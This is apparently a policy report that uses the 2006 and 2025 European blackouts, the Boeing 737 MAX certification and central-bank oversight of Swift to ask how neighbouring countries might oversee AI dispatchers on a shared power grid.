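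The investigators named two main causes of the 4 November power cuts. E.ON's grid did not meet the N-1 rule, and the companies had not coordinated well enough. The investigators came from the grid companies themselves, their chairman worked for TenneT, and they did not audit the companies' data. But Agence Europe's *Responsibility for 4 November power cuts laid at door of E.ON* (2007) reports that the EU's energy commissioner, Andris Piebalgs, also blamed two serious errors by E.ON, along with structural weaknesses in the network. The rules already required the calculation that E.ON skipped. UCTE had only just begun to check whether its members followed the rules, in a pilot scheme that relied on the companies' own assessments.

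### What a regional centre can order

In December 2006, Piebalgs planned to propose a formal European group of grid companies and common security standards, according to Agence Europe's *Piebalgs to propose measures for enhancing cooperation between transmission system operators* (2006). That group is now ENTSO-E, which has 40 member companies from 36 countries (ENTSO-E, 2026).

EU law later added regional coordination centres, which examine the grids of several countries together. The consolidated text of Regulation 2019/943 (European Union, 2024) sets out their powers. Each region's grid companies had to have a centre working by July 2022. The companies sit on its management board, but the board has no say in its daily work, and the centre must act independently of company and national interests. The region's national regulators jointly approve the centre's establishment and costs, under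 the European Union's *Duties and powers of regulatory authorities with respect to regional coordination centres*.

The centres have 16 standing tasks, and for two of them they issue "coordinated actions", which grid companies must carry out. One of these two tasks is to calculate how much power traders may send across borders. The other is a security analysis, which checks the region's whole grid for failures that could spread.

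A grid company may refuse a coordinated action only if carrying it out would breach its operational security limits, for example by overloading one of its lines. It may not refuse because of higher costs or a government's objection. The company must promptly give its detailed reasons to the centre and to the other grid companies in the region. The centre then assesses how the refusal affects the others and may propose different actions.

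For the other 14 tasks, the centres issue only recommendations. These tasks include planning outages, deciding how much reserve capacity the region needs, and checking that national emergency plans are consistent. A company can depart from a recommendation for any reason if it explains why to the centre and the other companies. Any company in the region can ask the centre to review a recommendation or a coordinated action. A coordinated action stays in force during the review unless it would breach a company's security limits.

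These powers have gaps. Each company sets its own security limits under common EU rules, so it partly decides when it can refuse. The centre cannot operate a company's equipment. It can report problems to national regulators, and it must publish how far the companies carried out the actions it called for and followed its recommendations, leaving out confidential details.

A regional centre might have prevented the 2006 blackout. Its security analysis would have covered both ends of the linking line, and it could have ordered the companies to reduce the flow before the ship sailed. But it would have needed to know about the new time, which E.ON had left out of its forecast. Even now, a centre's advice on when to schedule an outage is only a recommendation. Once the line was overloaded, at about 22:07, there was too little time to consult anyone.

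### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Nearly 60 million people live there, and the last of them got electricity back about 17 hours later, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). The expert panel that published its conclusions in March 2026 was better placed than the 2006 committee to judge the companies, because its 49 members included national regulators as well as grid companies. It was also better placed because its two chairs came from the Austrian and Hungarian grid companies, which the blackout had not affected.

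This was Europe's first blackout from excessive voltage. Voltage is roughly the electrical pressure in a network, and it tends to rise when lines carry little power. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can lower it by absorbing reactive power.

Shortly after noon on 28 April 2025, power began to swing back and forth between Iberia and the rest of Europe. The Spanish and French grid companies followed a protocol they had agreed in advance, connecting more lines and reducing the flow between the two countries. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) says that these steps calmed the swings but raised the voltage, though not beyond permitted limits. The rise in voltage, a side effect of the agreed protocol, helped cause the blackout.

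At 12:32:57 a transformer in the Granada area disconnected itself, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later it lost 727 megawatts in Badajoz, and another 928 megawatts in the next second, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Generators that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had opened. Automatic switches cut off customers, as they had in 2006, but this could not correct the excessive voltage.

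Several things had gone wrong in Spain beforehand. Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators disconnected. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required, and the rules set no financial penalty for this. Dispatchers had to switch the shunt reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected.

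Spain's grid company, Red Eléctrica, disagrees with the power companies about who was to blame for the blackout. A power station in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before, and Red Eléctrica decided not to replace it for the next day. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, found that fewer power stations were scheduled to control voltage on the day of the blackout than on any other day recorded in 2025. Iberdrola and Endesa sponsored its review, and because they own Spanish power stations, they had an interest in a finding against the grid company. Red Eléctrica (2025) replied that its calculations always assumed that power stations would meet their legal obligations. Power Technology reported that a Spanish government inquiry faulted both sides.

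The regional check did not catch the danger. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) says the regional coordination centre had found the Iberian grid secure, with no breach of the N-1 rule. That rule tests for the loss of one line or power station at a time, but in Spain many generators disconnected within seconds for a shared reason. The centre probably shared Red Eléctrica's assumption about how the power stations would behave, since the grid companies supply much of its data.

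With closer coordination, Spain's voltage limit could have been nearer to its neighbours', or someone could have checked whether power stations were following the rules. But a regional coordination centre instructs grid companies and cannot make a Spanish solar plant change its settings. Nobody in another country could have helped in the 24 seconds between the first large loss of generation and the separation from France.

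All of Portugal lost power despite its stricter voltage limit, because its grid was connected to Spain's. No generator in Portugal disconnected until the Spanish collapse was almost complete. The rest of the European grid suffered no significant disturbance, and the links from France and Morocco helped Spain restart later that day.

The causes the panel identified all concern engineering and supervision, and AI is not among them. ENTSO-E's board chair, Damian Cortinas, said nothing in the earlier factual findings indicated a cyber-attack, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

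### Control from abroad

Equipment manufacturers, as well as operators, can reach the controls of many generators on Europe's grid. Solar panels and batteries need an inverter, a device that converts their direct current into the grid's alternating current. Manufacturers often connect to inverters over the internet to repair or update them, and may be able to switch them off through the same connection. Chinese companies make a large share of Europe's inverters.

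In November 2024 Lithuania's parliament barred manufacturers based in countries it considers a threat to national security, including China, from remotely accessing the control systems of solar, wind and storage plants larger than 100 kilowatts. The law did not prohibit Chinese equipment. The ban took effect for new plants in May 2025, and existing plants had another year to comply. Lithuania had particular reason to worry about foreign control because its grid was synchronized with Russia's and centrally controlled from Moscow until it joined the continental European grid in February 2025.

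Some evidence suggests that manufacturers could use such access to cause harm. Reuters reported in May 2025 that somebody in China had disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere the previous November. The incident led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. Reuters could not determine how many devices were affected. This is much weaker evidence than a proven attack on a grid, but the power to switch off equipment is dangerous even if a company uses it only in a sales dispute.

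The three large losses that began the Iberian collapse came to about 2,000 megawatts, but the voltage in Spain was already unusually high. Switching off 2,000 megawatts of solar power on a normal day would not necessarily black out a country, because the companies on the continental grid hold enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts. But a hostile manufacturer could choose a bad day and switch off inverters in several countries at once.

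Lithuania's ban could not protect it if a manufacturer shut down inverters in Germany and Poland, because Lithuania's grid frequency would fall with everyone else's. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict high-risk suppliers across 18 critical sectors, including energy. A common rule would close the gap left by a single country's ban. But it would also take some of the choice of suppliers away from national governments, which disagree about how dangerous Chinese equipment is. Replacing the equipment would also cost money.

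An AI developer that can update a grid company's system from abroad has the same kind of access as a manufacturer. Lithuania's approach of cutting the manufacturer's connection would work for an AI model running on the operator's own machines, but not for one running on the developer's computers.

### Which decisions about an AI dispatcher could a regional centre take?

The two blackouts also support giving machines more control. E.ON's control room had no software to run the N-1 calculation automatically, and Spanish dispatchers could not switch in the remaining reactors fast enough. An AI dispatcher could do both within seconds. But if it had been given 3,000 amperes as the linking line's limit, it could have made E.ON's mistake faster, and if it had assumed that Spain's power stations would follow the rules, it would have planned as badly as Red Eléctrica did. Neighbouring countries therefore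 have as much interest in the data an AI dispatcher uses as in the dispatcher itself.

A regional centre could apply the N-1 rule to the AI system, treating it as another component that might fail. The centre would assume that a failure could affect everything the system had permission to change. If the system could cut output by 5,000 megawatts, its worst error would exceed the 3,000-megawatt reserve and put other countries at risk. The centre could then ask the grid company to halve the amount of output the system can change or to reduce cross-border trade. If three companies in the region used the same model, the centre would have to treat the failure of all three systems as a single failure.

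Engineers can calculate where power will flow when a line disconnects, but not which orders a faulty AI system will give. They would therefore have to plan for the worst orders its permissions allow, which would be impossible if the system could expand those permissions.

| Decision | What a regional centre can do under present law |
|---|---|
| How much cross-border trade to allow while the AI system has control | Issue a coordinated action |
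| How to guard against the system's worst error | Issue a coordinated action, if the method for the security analysis covers such errors |
| When to update the system or take it out of service | Issue a recommendation, if the companies treat this as a planned outage |
| How much reserve to hold in case the system fails | Issue a recommendation |
| Whether the system may start work at all | Nothing binding |
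| Who may supply it or have remote access to it | Nothing binding |

The countries of a region could strengthen the third and fourth rows without new EU legislation. Regulation 2019/943 allows them to decide jointly, after a consultation, that a centre may issue coordinated actions on any of its other standing tasks. For example, they could require a company to obtain a time slot before updating its AI dispatcher, so that it couldn't change the date as casually as E.ON did. All the region's governments would have to agree, including the one whose company wanted to use the AI.

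Approving the system is harder to fit into present law. The Commission or a member state can propose new advisory tasks for the centres, which could include reviewing AI dispatchers. But only recommendations on the centres' standing tasks can be made binding, so a centre could advise against a neighbour's AI system without being able to stop it. Giving a centre a veto would require new legislation, as would giving it authority over power stations or AI developers, because its instructions bind only the grid companies.

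The centres also lack the staff for such a review. Their employees understand power flows, but judging whether a model will behave differently after an update takes other skills. A sensible division would have a body with those skills test the model, and each centre use its knowledge of power flows to estimate how much damage its region could absorb if the test were wrong.

EU law applies to only part of the shared grid. ENTSO-E's companies come from 36 countries, while the EU has 27 members, and EU rules bind countries outside the Union only where they have agreed to them. A Swiss company's AI dispatcher could endanger Italy or France as easily as a German company's could, so a veto that applied only within the EU would miss some control rooms that could cause such harm.

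## The Boeing 737 MAX: one regulator's approval accepted by others

An airliner needs a government's approval before it carries passengers, a condition that Europe's regional centres cannot impose on an AI dispatcher. But most countries rely heavily on the regulator of the country where an aircraft was designed, rather than examining it from scratch. Under this arrangement, the Boeing 737 MAX, an American airliner with a dangerous automatic control system, entered service in several parts of the world in 2017, and 346 people later died in two crashes. The system was conventional software, not AI, but it could move a vital part of the aircraft without the pilots' approval.

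### What the software could do

In 2011 Boeing faced a more fuel-efficient rival from Airbus. It fitted larger engines to the 737, which dates from 1967, instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low on the ground, so engineers mounted the engines further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled when its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was high. If that angle grows too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. In one steep test turn, pilots also felt the control column go slack where American rules require a smooth response.

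Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor reported a high angle of attack during manual flight, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) later found in flight tests that the aircraft needed MCAS to comply fully with handling rules but could fly and land safely without it, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). Losing MCAS was therefore much less dangerous than a false reading that set it off, which could be fatal.

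Boeing increased MCAS's authority during the design. The first version worked only at high speed, but flight tests revealed poor behaviour near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a version that also covered low speeds. Boeing had analysed the effects of failures for the earlier version, Revision C. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of regulators from ten authorities, found no documented safety analysis of any later revision, though the certified aircraft flew with Revision E. According to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing had reasoned that high speed was the critical case.

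Boeing counted on the pilots to correct MCAS if it went wrong. It assumed that they would recognise a fault within one second and respond within another three, figures taken from guidance for test pilots. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would move the stabiliser a little over one degree in those four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. Boeing also assumed that the crew would undo each movement before the next, so it considered repeated false activations no worse than one.

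JATR found no studies to support the four-second response time, and a NASA study had found that working airline pilots took much longer to respond, even to events they expected. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing never told its regulator or its customers about the test.

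### What regulators and pilots knew

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX after lessons on a computer, without simulator training. In 2013 a group of its employees worried that stressing the novelty of MCAS might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an older function called speed trim, and to keep their presentation to EASA consistent with that description.

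Boeing told the committee that its employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS to American and foreign regulators and had called it new. That may well be true, but regulators could know that MCAS existed without knowing how powerful it had become. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing did not submit certification documents on the change that greatly increased MCAS's power to lower the nose. Flight-test staff at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew of the change, but its certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told government auditors that they did not, according to Courthouse News.

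Pilots knew even less. On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing engineers had questioned MCAS's reliance on one sensor in 2015 and, in 2016, its ability to activate repeatedly. No rule required them to report these concerns to the FAA, and they did not.

### How the approval travelled

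Under international aviation rules, the state of design (the country that regulates the manufacturer) certifies that an aircraft's design is safe. For Boeing, that is the United States, where the FAA treated the MAX as a new version of an approved aircraft. Boeing therefore had to show compliance only for the parts that had changed and the parts those changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensors had not changed, so nobody had to review them again, even though a new function now depended on just one of them.

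The FAA also delegated much of the checking to Boeing. American law lets it appoint a manufacturer's employees to judge compliance on its behalf. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit for this, supervised by an FAA office of 45 people, 24 of them engineers. The FAA initially delegated about 40% of the plans for showing compliance, and more later. It first kept the safety documents on MCAS, then delegated those too.

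Most aviation authorities delegate some work, because manufacturers employ many of the people who understand the aircraft. JATR criticized the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, and found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, but it did not object to delegation itself. The panel believed the design would probably have been safer if the FAA had been involved. Even the FAA's limited oversight was more public supervision than the EU's AI Act requires for AI in infrastructure, where developers assess their own systems.

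Europe accepted the result through a safety agreement with the United States, in force since 2011, which lets EASA validate an American approval without repeating all the work. EASA concentrated on features presented to it as new, such as the engines, the electronically controlled spoilers and the cockpit displays. MCAS was "not adequately highlighted" to it as novel or critical. EASA had recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of how failures combine across the whole aircraft, but Boeing kept the analysis internal and did not update it for MCAS. Boeing received both the American certificate and the European validation in March 2017. EASA's head, Patrick Ky, later said that the agreement had gradually reduced the agency's involvement in FAA-approved projects, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

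Validation saved EASA a great deal of work on parts of the aircraft that worked. But the FAA relied on Boeing's account of MCAS, and EASA relied on both the FAA and Boeing. Both approvals therefore depended largely on one company's description of its own software, like the voters with shared errors in the earlier example.

Countries that accepted the American approval also relied on American assumptions about pilots, which did not hold everywhere. Boeing expected MAX pilots to be experienced on the previous 737, but the first officer on the Ethiopian flight that crashed had gone straight to the MAX. US airlines hire only pilots with an airline licence and 1,500 hours of flying, while some other countries let co-pilots fly with a lower licence.

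### Two crashes, five months apart

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A sensor, probably miscalibrated during an earlier repair, had fed MCAS a false angle. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). The aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight. That crew switched off the stabiliser's electric drive after three unwanted movements and flew on to Jakarta, so pilots could survive the fault if they worked out what to do.

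On 7 November the FAA told airlines to have pilots follow a revised procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. The order did not mention MCAS. EASA adopted it the same day. EASA had therefore accepted both the approval and the first remedy from the FAA, and the remedy again depended on pilots.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Its left angle-of-attack sensor had read 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3. The crew switched off the stabiliser's electric drive, as the procedure required, and then could not move the stabiliser with the hand-operated wheel. Turning that wheel takes more force the faster the aircraft flies and the further the stabiliser is out of position. The crew could stop the automation but had no workable way to fly the aircraft afterwards. Grid operators worry that they too could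 override an automated system and have no workable fallback.

On 11 March, China's regulator ordered the country's airlines to stop flying the 737 MAX. The FAA told foreign authorities that day that it was reviewing changes to MCAS, but it let the MAX keep flying. EASA suspended MAX flights on 12 March, including foreign airlines' flights into, out of and within the EU. Canada and the United States grounded the aircraft on 13 March, according to EASA.

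Foreign authorities had accepted the FAA's certificate but kept the power to stop accepting it without American permission, and China and Europe did so before the FAA acted.

### The joint review

The FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) in the spring of 2019 to examine how the agency had certified the MAX's flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, led 28 members from the FAA, NASA and the authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Ethiopia was not represented. The FAA members had not worked on certifying the MAX.

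JATR reported in October 2019 that Boeing had never assessed MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had split the description and safety analysis across several documents, which went to separate groups at the FAA, so nobody there could easily see how the whole system worked. The panel thought FAA staff would probably have demanded a special analysis if they had known the full details, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a way the regulations were not written to cover.

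It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding which standards applied to the MAX. HSToday reported that a later audit by the US transport department's inspector general concluded that they had followed the established process, but that its weak guidance had led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. Hart wrote in his covering letter that a complex aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe, because its systems may interact in ways that no regulation covers.

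The FAA wrote the panel's mandate and excluded from it the decision on when the MAX could fly again. American export controls and the secrecy of the accident investigations kept some information from the panel's members. The members did not have to agree on their recommendations, which made it easier for ten authorities, including China's and America's, to produce a frank document within months. Their advice was not binding, but the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that the agency dealt with every recommendation that applied to the MAX before it let the aircraft return to service.

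### Europe's separate review

EASA would not rely on the FAA's approval alone a second time. In the days after the grounding, it set four conditions for the aircraft's return to service, according to Wings Magazine. Investigators had to understand the two accidents well enough, EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes and make them mandatory, EASA had to complete its own wider review of the design, and pilots had to be adequately trained.

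The authorities shared much of the work. Brazil, Canada, Europe and the United States tested the new pilot training together. Boeing rewrote the software so that a false reading from one sensor could no longer drive the nose down as it had in the crashes. In August 2020, the FAA finished testing how the new design handled failures. EASA audited Boeing and the computer's supplier, flew the aircraft, and tested failures in simulators with its own pilots. Some of its results differed from those in Boeing's documents. EASA's main findings led to these requirements.

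| What EASA found | What it required |
|---|---|
| Damage to one bundle of wires could make the stabiliser move by itself | Separated wiring before any return to service |
| A false sensor reading gave pilots too much to do at once | A simpler procedure, with a way to silence the stall warning, and practical training |
| Boeing had based the autopilot's minimum height on pilots noticing a fault within half a second | A new minimum based on one second |
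| Boeing had not properly tested sensor failures during certain high-precision approaches | A ban on those approaches |
| The aircraft still depended too much on its angle-of-attack data | An improvement on the next model, the 737-10, then fitted to MAX aircraft already flying |

EASA also concluded that the faulty methods behind MCAS were "not an isolated case" at Boeing. It asked for and received Boeing's promise of better safety analysis for all later versions of the 737, which it could hardly have obtained while approving the company's aircraft with little scrutiny.

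### What a second opinion costs

Critics of repeated reviews have a good case. If fifty countries each examined every aircraft model, manufacturers would wait years, and small countries would need experts they do not have. A government could also invent safety objections to protect its own industry. Europe is home to Airbus, and China was in a tariff dispute with the United States when it grounded the MAX.

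About 20 experts worked on the European review for about 20 months, according to EASA (2020), or roughly 33 person-years if all of them worked full time. The review delayed the aircraft less than those figures suggest, because EASA worked alongside the FAA. EASA lifted its grounding on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA did so on 18 November 2020. Business Traveler USA's *Regulators Clear 737 Max for Return to Europe's Skies* (2021) reports that Brazil and Canada had also approved the aircraft before Europe did.

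It is harder to say what those 33 years of work achieved. The FAA would probably have dealt with the wiring anyway, since FAA (2022) lists other possible failures of the stabiliser among its seven safety issues. EASA's own tests led to the limits on the autopilot and on precision approaches, which are useful precautions but much less important than finding a second MCAS would have been. By then the whole industry was examining the aircraft. Twenty experts would have been far more useful in 2016, if they had been free to choose what to examine, because a second review guided by Boeing's list of new features might also have missed MCAS.

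A few independent reviews also bring most of the benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful review misses a serious fault one time in five. Two independent reviews would both miss it one time in 25, and three would all miss it one time in 125. A tenth review costs as much as the second and adds almost nothing. The arrangement for returning the MAX to service came close to a sensible compromise, because four authorities shared tests and EASA reserved its own judgement. Countries without such experts could then rely on several regulators that had checked separately.

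Suspicions that a regulator has trade motives are easier to settle when it publishes its reasons. EASA opened its proposed conditions to public comment and later published its findings, so Boeing, the FAA or anyone else could challenge them. The United States grounded the plane two days after China did, which made it hard to argue that China had acted only out of rivalry. A regulator that refuses approval without giving technical reasons deserves more suspicion.

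Refusing approval gives some countries more leverage than others. Boeing needed the European market, so EASA obtained changes to aircraft that would also fly elsewhere. A small country that refused alone could protect its own passengers, but it would probably lose some flights and have little influence on the design, so it would do better to act with other countries.

### Where an AI system differs

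MCAS followed fixed rules and a table of values, so engineers could work out what it would do at a given sensor reading and speed. The FAA could audit the new software to check that programmers had coded each safety requirement correctly. A model that has learned to balance a grid has no coded requirements to audit. Reviewers can test it in many situations but cannot check every order it might give, so a country that recognised another's approval would be relying on test results. Those results may not hold on a grid with different power stations or less experienced dispatchers, just as assumptions about American pilots were less reliable in Ethiopia.

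Updates are an even greater difficulty. Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS fell behind the software once, which was enough to undermine the approval. When Boeing redesigned the flight computer's software, the FAA needed about ten months from the end of initial testing to the final software audit. At that pace, developers would often replace an AI model before it was approved. EASA could also name the exact software version that airlines had to install, but a regulator could do this for a grid company only if the model ran on the company's own machines. Any international certification for AI would therefore need to specify which changes to a model end its approval.

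Refusing an aircraft is also simpler than refusing an AI system on a neighbour's grid. EASA could keep the MAX out of European airspace, and an aircraft's passengers are safe while it is grounded. A country that distrusts its neighbour's AI system can keep out a fall in frequency only by cutting the lines between them, which also cuts off the neighbour's help. Refusal would protect the country only if it came before the system started work.

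Regulators had more than four months after the first crash to find out what MCAS could do, and 157 people died in a second crash because the aircraft had not been grounded. If several grid companies ran the same faulty AI model, it could fail in all their control rooms on the same day.

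## Swift: one payment network overseen by many central banks

Swift runs the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. China and Europe could protect their passengers from the 737 MAX by closing their airspace to it, but few countries could protect themselves from a fault in Swift by leaving the network, because that would cut their banks off from most banks abroad. Instead, central banks have overseen the company together since 1998.

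Swift is a cooperative near Brussels that is owned by its users and holds no money. When a bank in Dhaka wants to pay a supplier in Hamburg, it sends a Swift message to a bank where it keeps euros, asking that bank to debit its account and pass the money on. The second bank acts because it trusts that the message came from the Dhaka bank and that nobody altered it. In 2023 Swift carried 11.9 billion messages among about 11,800 users in more than 200 countries, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024). Payments made up 45% of the traffic on its main service, and securities trades made up half.

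### Who oversees Swift, and what they see

The National Bank of Belgium leads the oversight because Swift is a Belgian company. The bank works with the European Central Bank and the central banks of the ten other countries in the G10, a group of eleven rich economies. Senior officials from these banks decide what to examine and what to recommend, and a technical group does the detailed work.

In 2012 they added a wider Oversight Forum with 15 more authorities. Swift's list of these includes the authorities of China, India, Brazil and Russia. The Forum discusses the inner group's conclusions and priorities but does not set them. Seats go mainly to countries that use Swift heavily. The 27 authorities oversee a network that reaches more than 200 countries and territories. Neither Bangladesh nor Iran has a seat.

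The oversight rests on memoranda of understanding rather than a treaty. The National Bank of Belgium has one with Swift and one with each G10 central bank, according to its head of Swift oversight in the journal Financial Forum. In 2007 the overseers published five expectations: Swift should identify and manage its risks, keep information secure, stay reliable and recover quickly from failures, plan its technology, and tell users what they need to know. All five concern how well the network runs, and none determines who may use it.

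The overseers check on Swift by reading its board papers, security audits and incident reports and by questioning its staff. They also make visits, and in 2023 officials from several central banks spent a week examining how Swift manages its suppliers, partly because an attacker might hide malicious code in a supplier's software update.

### Persuasion, and the Belgian law behind it

For more than 25 years the overseers relied mainly on what central bankers call moral suasion, making recommendations to Swift's board and managers, who remained responsible for the network. According to Swift, oversight gives the company no certificate, approval or authorisation, so the central banks have never had a joint licence that they could withdraw.

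Swift had good reason to listen anyway, because banks own it and many of them answer to the same central banks in other matters. But the overseers' dealings with Swift are largely confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether persuasion worked or whether the overseers asked only for what Swift would accept.

The overseers came to want a firmer arrangement, set in law. *The 2025 Financial and Market Infrastructures and Payment Services Report* (Versluys, 2025), an article by National Bank staff, gives three reasons: Swift was using more new and off-the-shelf technology, it was offering more services in competition with other companies, and geopolitics had changed. The G10 overseers planned to agree on the law's content before anyone took it to Belgium's parliament, so countries with no authority over a Belgian company helped shape the law that binds it. The parliament passed it in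 April 2025.

*Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (Van den Heuvel, 2024) sets out the new powers. The right-hand column lists them as Van den Heuvel, the bill's sponsor, tabled them.

| Subject | Under persuasion | Under the Belgian bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Swift, by agreement | Any provider established in Belgium that handles at least a billion financial messages a year, averaged over three years |
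| Information | What Swift supplies under its agreement with the National Bank | Whatever the National Bank needs for its oversight, possibly including data on individual transactions |
| Inspection | Visits by arrangement | Inspections in Belgium and abroad, though not by force |
| Serious incidents | Incident reports | Notice to the National Bank by the end of the same day |
| Disagreement | Recommendations | Orders with deadlines, daily penalties, fines, and the replacement of managers |

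The daily penalties would hardly deter a company of Swift's size. They are capped at €50,000 a day and €2.5 million in total, so at the maximum rate they would run out after 50 days. Fines of up to 10% of annual turnover are more serious, and so is the power to appoint a commissioner who must approve the company's decisions. Although the National Bank does not license Swift, it can also act before any breach if Swift's business threatens the stability of financial transactions.

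The other central banks received none of these powers. The National Bank must consult them before it issues new guidance under the law, but it need not follow their advice, and the law prevails where it conflicts with the cooperative arrangement. Leaving enforcement to one member avoids the paralysis that critics of shared decisions fear, but it requires the others to trust Belgium to use its powers on everyone's behalf. Belgium has some reason to do so, since the other central banks could tell their own countries' banks to rely less on Swift.

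The law was due to take effect in early 2026, and the National Bank expected to designate Swift under it that year. Swift has replaced its board with the two-tier structure that the law requires. Swift reports that the new supervisory board, which has four independent directors among its 15 members, first met on 6 October 2026. Shareholders had approved the members in June, subject to the regulator's approval, according to Swift's *Supervisory Board Nominations*. The stronger powers are too new to have a track record, so the two tests below concern the years when overseers relied on persuasion.

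### The theft from Bangladesh's central bank

In February 2016 thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 payment orders over Swift in the bank's name. The orders, for nearly $1 billion in total, went to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept dollars. The New York Fed paid five of them, worth $101 million, and blocked the rest. About $20 million came back from Sri Lanka after a misspelt name raised suspicion, but $81 million reached the Philippines, where most of it disappeared through casinos.

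The thieves used the customer's connection and valid credentials, so the orders looked genuine. They had not broken into Swift's network, and Swift could have met every expectation for its own systems and still delivered the orders. The bank that paid was the New York Fed, which helps oversee Swift.

Swift responded with a Customer Security Programme. Every user must now apply security controls to the equipment that connects it to the network, and report whether it does. Swift later required these reports to be assessed. The overseers and groups of Swift's users help review the controls each year, and the 2024 version made one recommended control mandatory.

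Swift told the overseers that incidents at its customers had since become less common. The National Bank of Belgium wrote in 2024 that no customer had reported a fraudulent message over the network since the beginning of 2021. These figures include only what banks report to Swift, and banks were also improving their defences for other reasons. Still, about three years without a reported case among more than 11,000 users is a good result for a programme that no treaty required.

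The programme worked less well where it depended on national authorities. The overseers wanted each country's bank supervisors to use the reports when deciding which banks to inspect. The right supervisors were hard to find in countries that have several, and those who did join used the reports less than the overseers had hoped. A supplier that everyone needs can set a minimum standard for customers worldwide faster than governments could negotiate one, but finding out whether a bank tells the truth about its security still requires an inspector in that bank's country.

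### Who gets cut off

All the overseers wanted to stop thieves. They had no such common interest when governments began to use Swift for sanctions.

In March 2012, because of Iran's nuclear programme, the EU barred companies from providing financial messaging to Iranian banks it had sanctioned. As a Belgian company, Swift had to obey, and it disconnected about 30 banks within days. American politicians had pressed for the same result, and a Senate committee had backed a bill that threatened Swift with penalties. Most of the banks reconnected in 2016, after Iran accepted limits on its programme and the EU lifted the ban.

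The second disconnection is more revealing because EU law did not require it. The United States left the nuclear agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. European governments wanted to preserve the agreement, and the EU forbade its companies to comply with the restored American measures. The US Treasury then warned that Swift could face sanctions if it served the Iranian banks on the American list. In November Swift suspended some Iranian banks, calling the step regrettable but necessary for the stability of the wider financial system, and did not mention the American sanctions. Many of the banks that own Swift could not do business without access to dollars, and the EU could offer them nothing comparable.

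After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU, the United States, Britain and Canada jointly announced they would remove selected Russian banks from Swift. On 2 March the EU published a rule barring messaging services to seven of them from 12 March, and in June it added Sberbank, the largest Russian bank. It left Gazprombank connected because several European countries were paying for Russian gas through it.

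The overseers had no authority over any of these decisions. Russia's central bank belonged to the Oversight Forum, but this did not protect the Russian banks. The National Bank of Belgium (2023) describes its role in 2022 as closely monitoring how the crisis affected the institutions it oversees. Swift kept working for everyone else, and its traffic grew by 4.5% in 2023. Oversight of reliability continued to work through all three episodes, but access depended on the EU, whose law binds Swift, and on the United States, which could ruin Swift's owners.

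There are reasonable grounds for keeping oversight of Swift separate from decisions about sanctions. Sanctions are a matter for elected governments, and central bankers have no mandate to decide them. The 2022 measures were also in a sense a shared decision, because all 27 EU governments had to agree. If the overseers had held a veto, Russia's central bank, or a sympathetic one, could have argued inside the group for keeping Russian banks connected. Yet the exception for Gazprombank suggests that governments making such decisions spare the connections they need themselves.

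A dispute can also harm users who had no part in it. Euroclear, another Belgian company that the National Bank supervises, holds securities for investors around the world. Western sanctions required it to freeze Russian assets, and Russia responded by freezing assets that belonged to Euroclear's clients. Saffer, one of Versluys's co-authors, takes this as evidence that even robust financial infrastructure can only partly insulate itself from geopolitical shocks.

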